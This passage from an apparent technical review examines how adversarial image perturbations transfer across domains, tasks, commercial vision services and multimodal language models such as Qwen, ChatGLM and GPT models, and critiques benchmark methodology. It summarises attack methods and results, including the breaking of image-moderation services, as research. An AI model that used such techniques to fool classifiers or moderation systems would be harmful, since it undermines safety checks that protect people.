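The attack's success rate falls by only 7 points when paintings replace photographs, but by about 40 when CheXNet replaces the ImageNet classifier. So the attack depends much less on having the target's images than on having a classifier trained on them. CheXNet and ResNet-152 also differ in architecture. That difference is unlikely to explain the 40-point drop by itself, but the experiment doesn't rule that out. The ImageNet DenseNet-121 has the same architecture as CheXNet, and it wasn't easy to fool either. It changed its label on 20.5% of the X-ray generator's images at 10/255, compared with 17.1% for noise.

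Even the CheXNet test may not fully separate the two domains. Networks for medical images often start from ImageNet weights, and if CheXNet did, some of its features came from the target's training images.

### From ImageNet to birds, cars and house numbers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, reversed the direction. They trained generators on ImageNet photographs against ImageNet classifiers, then tested them on classifiers for seven other datasets. Their attack, BIA, ignores the labels and tries to make the features of the altered image as unlike those of the original as possible:

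$$\min_\theta \; \cos\big(f^L(x'),\, f^L(x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the generator's weights, and $f^L$ gives the source's features at a chosen layer $L$. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues chose the third pooling layer, near the middle of the network.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lose on their whole test sets at 10/255. Each of the last three rows is an average over three targets, one built on ResNet-50 and two on networks from the SENet family.

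| Target dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD from VGG-16 | BIA from VGG-16 | BIA from DenseNet-169 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 14.2 | 36.4 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 26.3 | 51.8 | 35.3 |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 3.3 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0% | 1.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 86.9% | 6.6 | 39.0 | 56.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.6% | 4.6 | 33.7 | 59.2 |
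| FGVC Aircraft | 92.1% | 8.4 | 46.7 | 68.8 |

Cross-domain transfer varies too much in these tests to summarize with a single rate. The same generator lowers one target's accuracy by 6 points and another's by 52, and the source that works better against bird classifiers works worse against CIFAR-10 classifiers. Zhang and colleagues retrained the VGG-16 generator five times with different seeds, and the standard deviation on any target they checked was at most 1.9 points, so random variation in the generator's training doesn't explain these gaps.

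The attack seems to weaken very little when it moves to a new domain with fine-grained targets (birds, cars and aircraft). The BIA generator from VGG-16 removes 63% of the clean accuracy of the ResNet-50 targets, compared with 66% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

The fine-grained models are probably more similar to ImageNet models than the cross-domain setting suggests. They normalize inputs with the same constants as ImageNet models, while the CIFAR, STL-10 and SVHN targets use others, so they may have started from ImageNet weights, like the fine-tuned classifiers in the previous section. ImageNet also contains many birds and vehicles. A perturbation may also fool a bird classifier more easily than one that only separates birds from cars, because distinguishing sparrows from each other depends on small details.

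Zhang and colleagues didn't test noise of equal size, but another of their experiments is a rough substitute. They trained a BIA generator on bird photographs, against a bird classifier, and used it with the same perturbation limit of 10/255. It lowered accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, compared with 36 and 52 for the ImageNet generator. The perturbation limit alone therefore can't explain the ImageNet generator's results on those datasets. On STL-10, the two generators do about equally well, so the loss there could be little more than what any perturbation of that size would cause.

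Recent papers have kept this design. *AIM* (2025) also trains a generator on ImageNet against VGG-16 and tests it on three other datasets. *NAT* (2025) repeats the fine-grained tests and finds an average accuracy of 50.9% under BIA, close to the original 51.1%. Its own attack lowers the average from 90.8% on clean images to 40.9%. The average falls to 18.0% with 10 queries to the target and to 12.4% with 40, but these are not ordinary transfer rates because the attacker can try several versions of an image.

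### Scoring detectors and segmenters

A detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box, and a segmenter labels every pixel. Neither gives the image one label that could be right or wrong, so researchers use scores that measure how well the predicted regions match the true ones. The basic quantity is intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

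which is the area that the predicted region $P$ and the true region $T$ share, divided by the area they cover together.

- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) scores a segmenter by computing this ratio for all the pixels of each class and averaging over the classes.
- Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector by the share of its boxes that are right, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector and then over the classes. A box is right if its label is correct and its IoU with the true box is high enough, often at least 0.5.

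*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, lists both success rates and drops in performance as measures of transfer. For detection and segmentation, the drop is the usual choice. If mAP falls from 70 to 56, the detector has lost 14 points, or a fifth of its original score, but this doesn't mean the attack fooled it on a fifth of the images. The detector may miss one object in many images or every object in a few, and false detections also lower the score. mAP and mIoU also measure different things, so a larger drop on one task doesn't show that the task is easier to attack.

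### Detectors and segmenters with the same backbone

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, made adversarial examples directly on detectors and segmenters. Their attack picks a wrong label for every pixel or candidate box, then raises the scores of the wrong labels and lowers those of the right ones. Each step targets only the pixels or boxes that the model still labels correctly, and the attack stops when none are left or after 150 steps for detectors and 200 for segmenters.

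The tests used two detectors and two segmenters on 687 images. The table shows the drop in the target's score, in points of mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmenters.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Detector, ZFNet | Detector, VGG-16 | Segmenter, AlexNet | Segmenter, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector, ZFNet | – | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Detector, VGG-16 | 1.9 | – | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| Segmenter, AlexNet | 1.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 |
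| Segmenter, VGG-16 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 1.7 | – |
| Score on clean images | 56.8 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 54.9 |

Only the pair with the same backbone shows much transfer, even though its two models perform different tasks. Adversarial examples barely transfer between two detectors with different backbones. Changing the task still matters, since in a larger test with two VGG-16 detectors trained on overlapping data, adversarial examples made for one detector lowered the other's score by 24 points in one direction and 37 in the other.

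Xie and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are closely tied to the architecture. Shared starting weights could also explain the result, since detectors and segmenters usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and the two VGG-16 models may have begun with identical weights. Testing the perturbations on a VGG-16 segmenter trained from scratch would distinguish between the two explanations.

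This study has the best control for perturbation size. Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps every value but destroys the pattern. The shuffled versions lowered each network's score by at most about half a point. They ran this test on the source models and within each task, not on the pairs in the table, but size alone can't explain a 12-point drop when perturbations of the same size barely affected any of the networks.

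The low numbers elsewhere in the table are weak evidence of what a stronger attack could do, because the perturbations are tiny, with an average size that converts to an RMSD of less than 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. In a test on only 110 images, adding together the perturbations from all four models lowered the mAP of a fifth network, a detector built on ResNet-101, from 80.2 to 64.5.

### From classifiers to other tasks

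In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) allowed much larger perturbations, up to 16/255, and made the examples on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Their attack lowers the standard deviation of the values in one layer's feature map, much like lowering a photograph's contrast so that objects are harder to see. It needs no labels and no loss function for the target's task.

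A simplified model shows why this could work. Suppose a later part of the network scores an object as a weighted sum of $n$ features, $s = w \cdot a$. Lowering the standard deviation moves every feature a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards their mean $\bar a$, so the score changes by

$$\Delta s = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(a_i - \bar a) = -\eta\,(n-1)\,\text{Cov}(w, a)$$

When the network recognizes the object, large weights tend to coincide with large features, so their covariance is positive and the score falls. This argument applies better to detectors than to classifiers, because a detector stops reporting an object once its score is too low, while a classifier changes its label only if another label's score falls less.

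With VGG-16 as the source, dispersion reduction lowers the mAP of the detector Faster R-CNN to 2.5 on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects. It lowers the mAP of another detector, YOLOv3, to 19.8 and the mIoU of the segmenter DeepLabv3 to 17.2. Ordinary MI-FGSM with 100 steps is nearly as effective on Faster R-CNN (4.4) and slightly more effective on YOLOv3 (19.0), so cross-task transfer doesn't depend on dispersion reduction's special objective. According to the paper's introduction, dispersion reduction leaves 52% less mAP and 31% less mIoU than the best earlier attack, but the averages in the main results are 12.8 against 16.7 mAP and 20.0 against 25.9 mIoU, about 23% lower in both cases.

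In these results, the source model didn't have to match the detector's backbone. Faster R-CNN was built on a ResNet-50, but under a weaker PGD attack, examples from VGG-16 left it with a lower score than examples from ResNet-152 did (9.7 against 13.8). Xie and colleagues probably got different results because their perturbations were far smaller. Lu and colleagues' main tables have no row for clean images or for noise, so they don't show how far the scores fell or how much of that fall noise of the same size would cause. The missing noise row matters more, because scores near zero leave little doubt that the detectors usually did far better on clean images.

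Lu and colleagues also tested Google's text-recognition service on 100 images from a set of photographs that contain writing. They treated the service's output on the original images as correct, so the clean score is 100% by definition. The service recognized 4.1% of the words after dispersion reduction on VGG-16, compared with 15.9% after MI-FGSM. This test also had no noise control, and any change of 16/255 may easily disturb small letters.

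### Low-level features and defended targets

Convolutional networks for different tasks may share their early layers' responses to edges and textures even when their later layers differ. The best evidence that attacks exploit this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained BIA generators against different layers of the same source model. Attacks on shallow or middle layers transferred better to other domains, while attacks on deep layers transferred better to other ImageNet models. With ResNet-152 as the source, a shallow layer worked best against CIFAR and the other coarse-grained targets, and a middle layer worked best against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. Each comparison used the same budget and target, so neither can explain the difference.

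Lu and colleagues also found that attacking the middle of VGG-16 worked best, and chose the convolutional layer just before the pooling layer that BIA uses. But attacking a shared layer isn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues used dispersion reduction on VGG-16 to attack the fine-grained classifiers at 10/255, the classifiers' average accuracy fell by less than 5 points, a smaller drop than PGD caused.

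Defending the target model can remove almost all of the effect. Fenaux and colleagues found that BIA raised the error of undefended ImageNet models by 26.32 points at a budget of 4/255, but raised that of defended CIFAR-10 models by at most 1.18 points at 8/255. The two groups also differ in dataset, but defence is the likelier cause because undefended CIFAR-10 models were very easy to fool in the same study.

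Earlier forms of adversarial training gave less protection. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings to fool an ImageNet Inception-v3. With perturbations of up to 16/255, its attacks succeeded 65% to 75% of the time against three adversarially trained ImageNet networks. For these targets they stopped training the generator early, because further training strengthened its attacks on standard models but weakened them on adversarially trained ones.

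## Tests against deployed commercial services

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers could download or train the target model. Tests on commercial services can show whether adversarial examples also fool systems whose architecture and training data the testers don't know. Because an outsider can't hold any part of the service fixed while varying another, these tests can't show why examples do or don't transfer.

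### Hosted models and finished products

In the earliest trials, companies hosted the classifiers but the testers supplied the training data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images to Amazon Machine Learning and Google Cloud Prediction, and each service automatically trained a classifier on them. Both classifiers were about 92% accurate on clean digits. The researchers then trained source models on labels that the hosted classifiers returned, and used FGSM on those models to alter 10,000 test digits with a budget of about 77/255. The Amazon classifier mislabeled 87.4% to 96.8% of the altered digits and the Google classifier 84.5% to 97.7%, depending on the source model and the number of queries. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports a misclassification rate of 84.2% in a similar trial on a classifier hosted by MetaMind.

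The testers knew the ten labels and had images from the same collection as the training data, but they didn't choose the learning method, which Amazon's documentation describes as logistic regression. In their own laboratory tests, more than 94% of examples transferred between any two logistic regressions at the same budget, so the Amazon result is about what they could have expected from a local experiment.

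*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that Google Cloud Prediction was meant for the user's own data, while Google Cloud Vision came already trained on large amounts of Google's data. The high transfer rates on the hosted digit classifiers are therefore weak evidence about Google Cloud Vision.

Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai without knowing its training data, its type of model or its full list of labels. They sent it 100 clean photographs, judged all the returned labels correct, and then sent 400 adversarial versions. They report that most of the untargeted examples succeeded but give no rate. For targeted examples, which were made to produce a particular wrong label on the source model, Clarifai returned labels irrelevant to the true one for 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks together.

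The four-network images were also more distorted, with an average RMSD of about 31 compared with 24, so the number of source models may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues didn't send Clarifai images with random noise, although noise with an RMSD of about 24 had fooled one network a third of the time in their laboratory tests. They judged by eye whether Clarifai's labels were wrong, which is hard to do consistently for thousands of images.

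### Counting errors when a service has its own labels

The largest field study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), tested Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. One task was to recognize objects from ten ImageNet classes, and the other was to classify faces as male or female, which Google's service didn't offer. Each task used 200 original images.

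These services return several labels, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS Rekognition returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three are correct, but a test that compared only the top label with ImageNet's label would count this result as an error.

Mao and colleagues therefore looked through each service's responses to the clean images and listed the labels they would accept for each class. They also set a confidence threshold for each service, chosen to discard doubtful labels without greatly lowering accuracy on clean images. If $P$ is the set of labels $l$ and scores $s$ that the service returns, $M_c$ the accepted labels for the true class $c$, and $\sigma$ the threshold, the service recognizes the image when

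$$\exists\,(l, s) \in P: \quad s > \sigma \;\text{ and }\; l \in M_c$$

Otherwise the image counts as misclassified. The misclassification rate is the number of misclassified images divided by the number of adversarial images sent, including those that did not fool the source model.

This rule is reasonable, but it misses some errors when the list of acceptable labels is broad, and it counts correct answers as errors when the list omits an acceptable label. For example, an image of a baseball still passes if the service recognizes only "Sports". Because the rule uses a threshold, an attack can also count as a success if it lowers the score for the right label from 55% to 45%, even if the service still ranks that label first. The rate also includes any images that the service would fail to recognize without an attack.

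### Rates on four services

Mao and colleagues made the adversarial images in 180 ways. For 162 of them, they varied the depth of a ResNet (three options), whether it was pretrained on ImageNet, its training data (ordinary, augmented or adversarial) and the attack (nine options). The other 18 apparently used VGG-16 and Inception v3. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26/255, which left faint but visible noise in some images.

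The table gives the misclassification rates for objects. The third column averages over all the ResNet settings. The last column comes from a separate test that moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, trying new random patterns until one fooled the source model or 1,000 had failed.

| Service | Confidence threshold | Adversarial images | Random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 39.1% |
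| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 10% | 6.4% | 25.4% |

On faces, the average rates were between 3% and 12%, depending on the service and on whether the true label was male or female.

The random patterns did better than the average attack on every service. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the overall size of the change (its L2 norm) matters more than the largest change to any one value. Across their attacks, the L2 norm correlated above 0.8 with the misclassification rate, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change. But their iterative attacks all reached the same limit per value, so the largest change could not vary much.

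The random patterns also make it unclear whether the services were reacting to adversarial directions at all or just to heavy noise. FGSM is the fairest comparison with the random patterns because it also changes almost every value by the full 0.1. The next table converts the study's regression results into average rates over the four services. The VGG column comes from an additional experiment with four pretrained VGGs of different depths. Step-LLC is the one-step version of the least-likely-class attack.

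| Attack | ResNet sources | VGG sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 21.2% | 30.9% |
| Step-LLC | 21.7% | 26.4% |
| PGD | 14.2% | 15.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | 9.2% | 9.1% |

The random patterns, which the attacker made without a gradient, average 29.4%. They aren't a pure noise control, because some of them fooled the source model. FGSM is well below that average with ResNet sources and about equal to it with VGG sources. VGG-16 alone may have reached roughly 37%, if its advantage over the other VGGs was the same under every attack. Overall, these figures are weak evidence that the source model's gradient helped to fool the services.

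Weak source models could be part of the reason. Mao and colleagues trained each on about 4,000 photographs from ten classes. When they started from a pretrained network, they retrained only its last layer. An attacker could use a full ImageNet classifier instead, as most of the laboratory studies did.

### Laboratory findings on the services

The attacks ranked in the same order as in the laboratory tests. One-step attacks transferred better than their iterative versions, and Carlini and Wagner's attack and two others that search for small perturbations transferred worst. The explanation for the laboratory results was that iterative attacks overfit to the source model, but on the services perturbation size could produce the same order, since FGSM uses more of the perturbation it is allowed.

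Mao and colleagues found no architecture that was clearly the best source of adversarial examples, whereas Su and colleagues had found that VGG's examples transferred far better than the rest. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the VGG sources in the table lead the ResNets by almost ten points under FGSM and lose that lead only under the weaker attacks.

Depth had no consistent effect. On objects, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did equally well, while VGG-16 beat VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 by about eight points. On faces, ResNet-18 did best of the three ResNets. The study presents this result as a correction to Demontis and colleagues, who favoured simpler source models but had varied regularization, not depth. VGG-16's advantage over both shallower and deeper networks could also come from one lucky training run.

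Pretraining the source model lowered the misclassification rate on objects by about two points but made the services slightly more likely to return the same wrong label as the source. On faces, it raised the error in both directions. Mao and colleagues argue that a single notion of similarity between source and target can't account for this, because greater similarity should raise both rates on objects. Pretraining, augmentation and adversarial training together explain only about 1% of the variation in the misclassification rate on objects, while the target service explains 64.5% and the choice of attack about another 24%.

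Raising Carlini and Wagner's confidence setting κ often did not make attacks on the services more successful. The gap between the source model's top two probabilities predicted success better than the gap between its top two logits, and is much less sensitive to the scale of the logits. Images that the source model misclassified before the attack also made more effective adversarial examples. These images are probably harder for the services too, so part of that advantage may come from errors the services would make without an attack.

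### Commercial vision services in 2025

Recent papers usually add a short test on a commercial service to show that a new attack works in practice. The transfer rates are often much higher than those measured in 2022, but the tests are small. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) used 50 images that the services classified correctly before the attack, and a ViT-B as the source model.

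| Attack | Baidu | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TGR | 78% | 78% |
| GNS | 76% | 74% |
| FPR, the paper's own | 86% | 80% |

Errors on clean images can't inflate these figures. The figures are close to the averages of 75% to 85% that the same attacks reach on laboratory models, but each has a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. FPR beats TGR by four images on Baidu and one on Alibaba.

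*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested attacks on Baidu's service, which can recognize more than 100,000 categories, using 60 random images. It measured how often the top label was wrong and how often all of the top five were wrong. The paper reports that its attack beat the others by at least five percentage points on both measures, though five points is only three of the 60 images.

In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Liu and Wang (2025) made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and counted a success whenever a service labeled the adversarial image differently from the clean one. This rule avoids having to decide which label is right, but it would count a change from "dog" to "puppy" as a success. On Alibaba's service, the success rate ranged from 11.6% to 92.5% depending on the attack. If the attacks shared the same perturbation limit, this spread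 is better evidence of real transfer than any single high rate, because sensitivity to noise would affect all of them.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested nine attacks on services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and reported the services' accuracy under attack. On unaltered images, the services were only 47% to 81% accurate by the study's criterion. A clean baseline matters because 19% to 53% of the images would have counted as errors without any attack.

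Alibaba's 6.4% in the earlier study and the 74% to 80% here come from different attacks, source models, images and definitions of success, and probably from different versions of the service. These rates therefore don't show that services have become easier to fool since 2022.

Newer tests include language models that read images. Their answers are harder to score than a label because "a dog", "a puppy on a lawn" and "someone's pet" can all describe one photograph correctly, and a caption can get the animal right but the setting wrong. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* asked Qwen and ChatGLM for a one-word label and counted any change from the answer for the clean image, even to a synonym. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked models whether an image and a caption matched. The attack succeeded less often against the GPT-5 models than against the GPT-4.1 models, but it altered the caption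 as well as the image, so a "no" doesn't show that the model misread the picture. Other studies use targeted attacks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) sorts answers by type and counts a reply as a perfect success if it names only the attacker's chosen class, while *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) checks whether descriptions fit a chosen target image. A model can fail one of these tests and pass another with the same picture, so none of the results can be used as an untargeted error rate.

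### Unknown processing and changing models

A service may resize, compress or filter an image before classifying it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that even routine compression can greatly weaken an adversarial perturbation, so a low transfer rate could result from the processing rather than the model. A high rate is also hard to interpret, because the company may have trained on the same public photographs as the source model, started from the same public backbone, or built a classifier that fails under any heavy disturbance. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple transformations, not optimized against any model, were enough to break deployed image-moderation services. Testing a service with noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation would at least distinguish this kind of fragility from transfer.

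Companies also replace the models behind a service without changing its name. *HAPI* (2022) collected about 1.76 million predictions from commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022. The services' performance changed substantially in that time, and several became less accurate on particular benchmarks. A transfer rate measured on a commercial service should therefore be reported with its date, since it may no longer describe the service a year later. By 2018, Google had replaced the Prediction service used in the 2016 trial with another product.

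## Audits of evaluation practice and standardized benchmarks

Laboratory studies can report very different results for the same attack, even when they use the same perturbation budget and the same two architectures. Three large evaluations retested many published attacks under common settings and help explain why. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) retested 12 attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. Zhao and colleagues covered 23, and Wang and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred, including targeted ones.

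| | Zhao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main source models | ResNet-50 | Four convolutional networks, three transformers | ResNet-50 |
| Targets | Three other convolutional networks, a ViT, 11 defences or deployed systems | 18 models of four types | Eight standard models, five defences |
| Images | 5,000 that four convolutional networks classify correctly | 5,000 that all seven sources classify correctly | 1,000 from a common test set |
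| Main budget | 16/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 10 with momentum, 50 for other iterative attacks | 40 for PGD | 10 |
| Measure | Target's error on all adversarial images | Target's error on those that fooled the source | Target's error on all adversarial images |

All three studies made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3. The next table gives Inception v3's error by each study's own measure. LinBP, one of the attacks, treats some of the source model's nonlinear layers as linear when it computes the gradient.

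| Attack | Zhao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD or I-FGSM | 43.6% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 55.8% | 27.6% | 37.4% |
| DI (random resizing) | 69.8% | 43.5% | 57.1% |
| TI (shifted images) | 63.0% | 14.2% | 38.9% |
| Variance tuning | 67.1% | 25.0% | 57.3% |
| LinBP | 82.8% | 55.6% | 47.5% |

Transfer rates differ by up to 49 percentage points between the studies, and the ranking of the attacks also changes. LinBP has a higher transfer rate than DI in two of the studies and a lower one in the third. Variance tuning, which corrects the gradient for how much it varies near the current input, transfers about as often as DI in one study and far less often in another.

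### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

Wang and colleagues found that many later attacks transfer less well than an older one of the same kind. Their summary score averages an attack's success over 13 models.

| Older attack and its score | Later attacks of the same kind that score lower |
| --- | --- |
| VMI-FGSM (2021), 52.7% | 9 of 19, including AdaMSI-FGM (2024), 39.9% |
| DEM (2020), 68.1% | 7 of 15, including MaskBlock (2025), 41.8% |
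| SGM (2020), 46.5% | 1 of 15: ANA (2025), 38.2% |

VMI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with variance tuning. DEM averages gradients over several randomly resized copies of the image, and SGM gives more weight to the gradient that flows through a ResNet's skip connections. The third row covers only attacks that alter a convolutional source model, as SGM does. ANA scores no better than plain MI-FGSM, at 38.3%.

An attack may score lower because it uses less computation. VMI-FGSM and DEM compute several gradients per step, so they use more computation than an attack that computes one. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of steps but not the amount of computation, and they recommend that future papers report it. AI-FGTM (2022) scores 36.3%, slightly below MI-FGSM, and both compute one gradient per step, so gradient count doesn't explain the difference.

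Another weakness of the summary score is that it mixes white-box success with transfer, because the 13 models include the ResNet-50 that most of the attacks used to generate their examples. FGSM scores 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%, but without the ResNet-50 the scores are 28.7% and 21.7%. I-FGSM's near-perfect white-box success hid most of the difference in transfer.

The results also contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that, for attacks on several source models, methods which adjust the models' weights or gradients outperform simple averaging. In their table, simple averaging scores 66.8%. Three of the four such methods they cite score less (59.7% to 66.2%), and the fourth, AdaEA, scores 67.1%.

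### Equal settings can mean different things

Zhao and colleagues examined attacks that transform the image before computing each gradient. In papers on newer attacks of this kind, the new attack often averaged gradients over many transformed copies per step, while an older attack, DI, used only one. With Inception v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, an attack that adds random noise had a transfer success rate of 68.6% with 20 copies, compared with 65.4% for DI with one. With 20 copies, DI reached 76.5%.

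With five copies each, DI (2019) had higher transfer rates than four later attacks on all four undefended targets. Admix (2021), which blends in a picture from another class, had the lowest rates. The study's explanation is that rates depend on how much each transformation changes the source model's score for its top label, and DI changed it most. Five attacks are too few to establish that explanation, but the effect of the number of copies is clear.

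In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Admix scores 56.6% and DI 49.6%. Admix probably scores higher because the benchmark runs the attacks more or less as published, so DI uses one copy and Admix several. DEM, which is essentially DI with several copies, beats Admix by more than 11 points, which supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues also isolated each attack's main idea, while Wang and colleagues added momentum by default.

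Both designs are reasonable for different purposes. An attacker choosing among published programs needs to know how each performs as released, while a researcher testing whether blending images works better than resizing them has to give both methods the same number of copies.

For some attacks, the difference between the two benchmarks is harder to explain. FIA, which disrupts the features that matter most to the source model's decision, fools Inception v3 88.4% of the time in one and 40.2% in the other. Its success rate is 19 points higher than DI's in Zhao and colleagues' results but 17 points lower in Wang and colleagues'. Differences in the number of steps, the layer attacked and the source model's weights could all contribute.

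The name "ResNet-50" can refer to different sets of weights. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models, has updated its ResNets with more robust versions trained with stronger data augmentation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, heavy augmentation made some models much weaker sources. Two papers that use torchvision's "ResNet-50" can therefore have source models of very different quality.

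### Which gains hold outside convolutional networks

Yu and colleagues tested whether improvements found on convolutional networks also appear on other types of model. They used seven transformers, four spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values, and three dynamic networks. The dynamic networks first process a shrunken version of the image, then process parts of it at full resolution only if their confidence is low.

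This table shows their average rates for each type of target, with ResNet-50 as the source. The IR attack penalizes interactions between different parts of the perturbation.

| Attack | Convolutional | Transformer | Spiking | Dynamic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 34.0% | 3.4% | 45.4% | 8.4% |
| TI | 28.8% | 4.6% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
| DI | 68.4% | 9.5% | 66.5% | 23.5% |
| SGM | 70.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% | 23.6% |
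| LinBP | 80.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 23.3% |
| IR | 59.3% | 9.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 20.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.3% | 7.3% | 66.1% | 19.6% |

Most of the attacks that improve on PGD do so on every type of target, but their ranking depends on the target. LinBP is the best attack on other convolutional networks. SGM is the best on transformers, though it fools them only one time in six. TI is the best on dynamic networks but does worse than PGD on convolutional ones.

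VMI-FGSM does slightly worse than MI-FGSM in every column. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, however, it easily beats MI-FGSM, and nine later attacks fail to match it. If Yu and colleagues ran VMI-FGSM for 40 steps, as they did PGD, overfitting might explain part of the difference.

The high transfer rates to spiking networks count those networks' clean errors as transfers, because only the seven source models had to classify the clean images correctly. Yu and colleagues attribute the high rates to the design of spiking networks. One spiking network misclassified 57.3% of the PGD examples made on a ViT, while no convolutional network misclassified more than 17% of them. Another conversion of the same underlying network misclassified 36.7%. A high clean error in the first conversion would also produce this pattern.

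Two attacks designed for ViT sources had mixed results. One attacks the predictions of all the ViT's blocks at once, and the other ignores the gradient through the attention weights. In Yu and colleagues' table, adding the all-blocks method to PGD raised the rate on all the convolutional, spiking and dynamic targets, but lowered it from 14.0% to 9.6% on Swin and from 36.4% to 32.0% on a larger ViT. They nevertheless conclude that both attacks improve transfer to every target.

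The choice of measure can also affect how attacks rank. The study calculates transfer rates only over images where the attack fooled the source model, ResNet-50, which IR did on only 92.8% of images. On VGG-16, IR's rate is 66.3% and MI-FGSM's is 62.0%. If none of the IR examples that failed on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, IR's rate over all images would be 61.6%, and its lead would disappear.

### Visible distortion at an equal budget

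Under the same per-pixel limit, the trained generator CDA changes the image even more than MI-FGSM does. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratios converted to RMSD, along with their LPIPS values. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes for the original and altered images, and a higher value means the images look less alike.

| Attack | RMSD | LPIPS | Error of Inception v3 |
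| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.175 | 43.6% |
| DI | 10.2 | 0.176 | 69.8% |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.225 | 88.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 0.290 | 55.8% |
| CDA (trained generator) | 15.7 | 0.337 | 97.8% |

CDA also has the highest transfer rate in the table, and some of its advantage over PGD may come from its 57% larger RMSD. But FIA transfers much better than MI-FGSM while changing the images less, so better transfer doesn't require more distortion.

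Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images made from ten originals. The students rated images from trained generators as the worst in quality. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found little correlation between transfer and the L2 norm of the perturbation. They did not test generators, which would have produced a wider range of distortions.

### Clean errors set a floor

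Zhao and colleagues report clean accuracy for every ImageNet target, so readers can check how much of an attack's reported success comes from images the target already misclassified before the attack. The table shows errors for six defended targets.

| Target | Clean images | PGD | CDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained, per-pixel limit (AT) | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.0% |
| Adversarially trained, per-pixel limit (FD) | 18.6% | 18.6% | 22.6% |
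| Adversarially trained, L2 limit | 23.0% | 61.2% | 73.2% |
| NRP, which cleans the image with a trained network | 9.8% | 78.9% | 3.9% |
| DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it again | 8.3% | 13.1% | 62.0% |
| PubDef, trained against transferred examples | 4.6% | 48.7% | 98.1% |

PGD's 22.1% result on AT shows no measurable transfer. The network trained with an L2 limit has almost the same clean error as AT, but its error rises by 38 points under attack.

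NRP makes fewer mistakes on CDA's adversarial images than on clean ones. Zhao and colleagues explain that NRP learned to remove perturbations like CDA's, so it may damage images that have none. DiffPure, by contrast, withstands PGD fairly well but fails against CDA's coarser patterns, even though its developers reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training provides.

The adversarially trained target in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also seems to have a high minimum error. Its error barely differs between FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and its lowest error under any untargeted attack is 38.4%. Its clean error is therefore at most about 38%, unless that attack corrected many of the target's mistakes.

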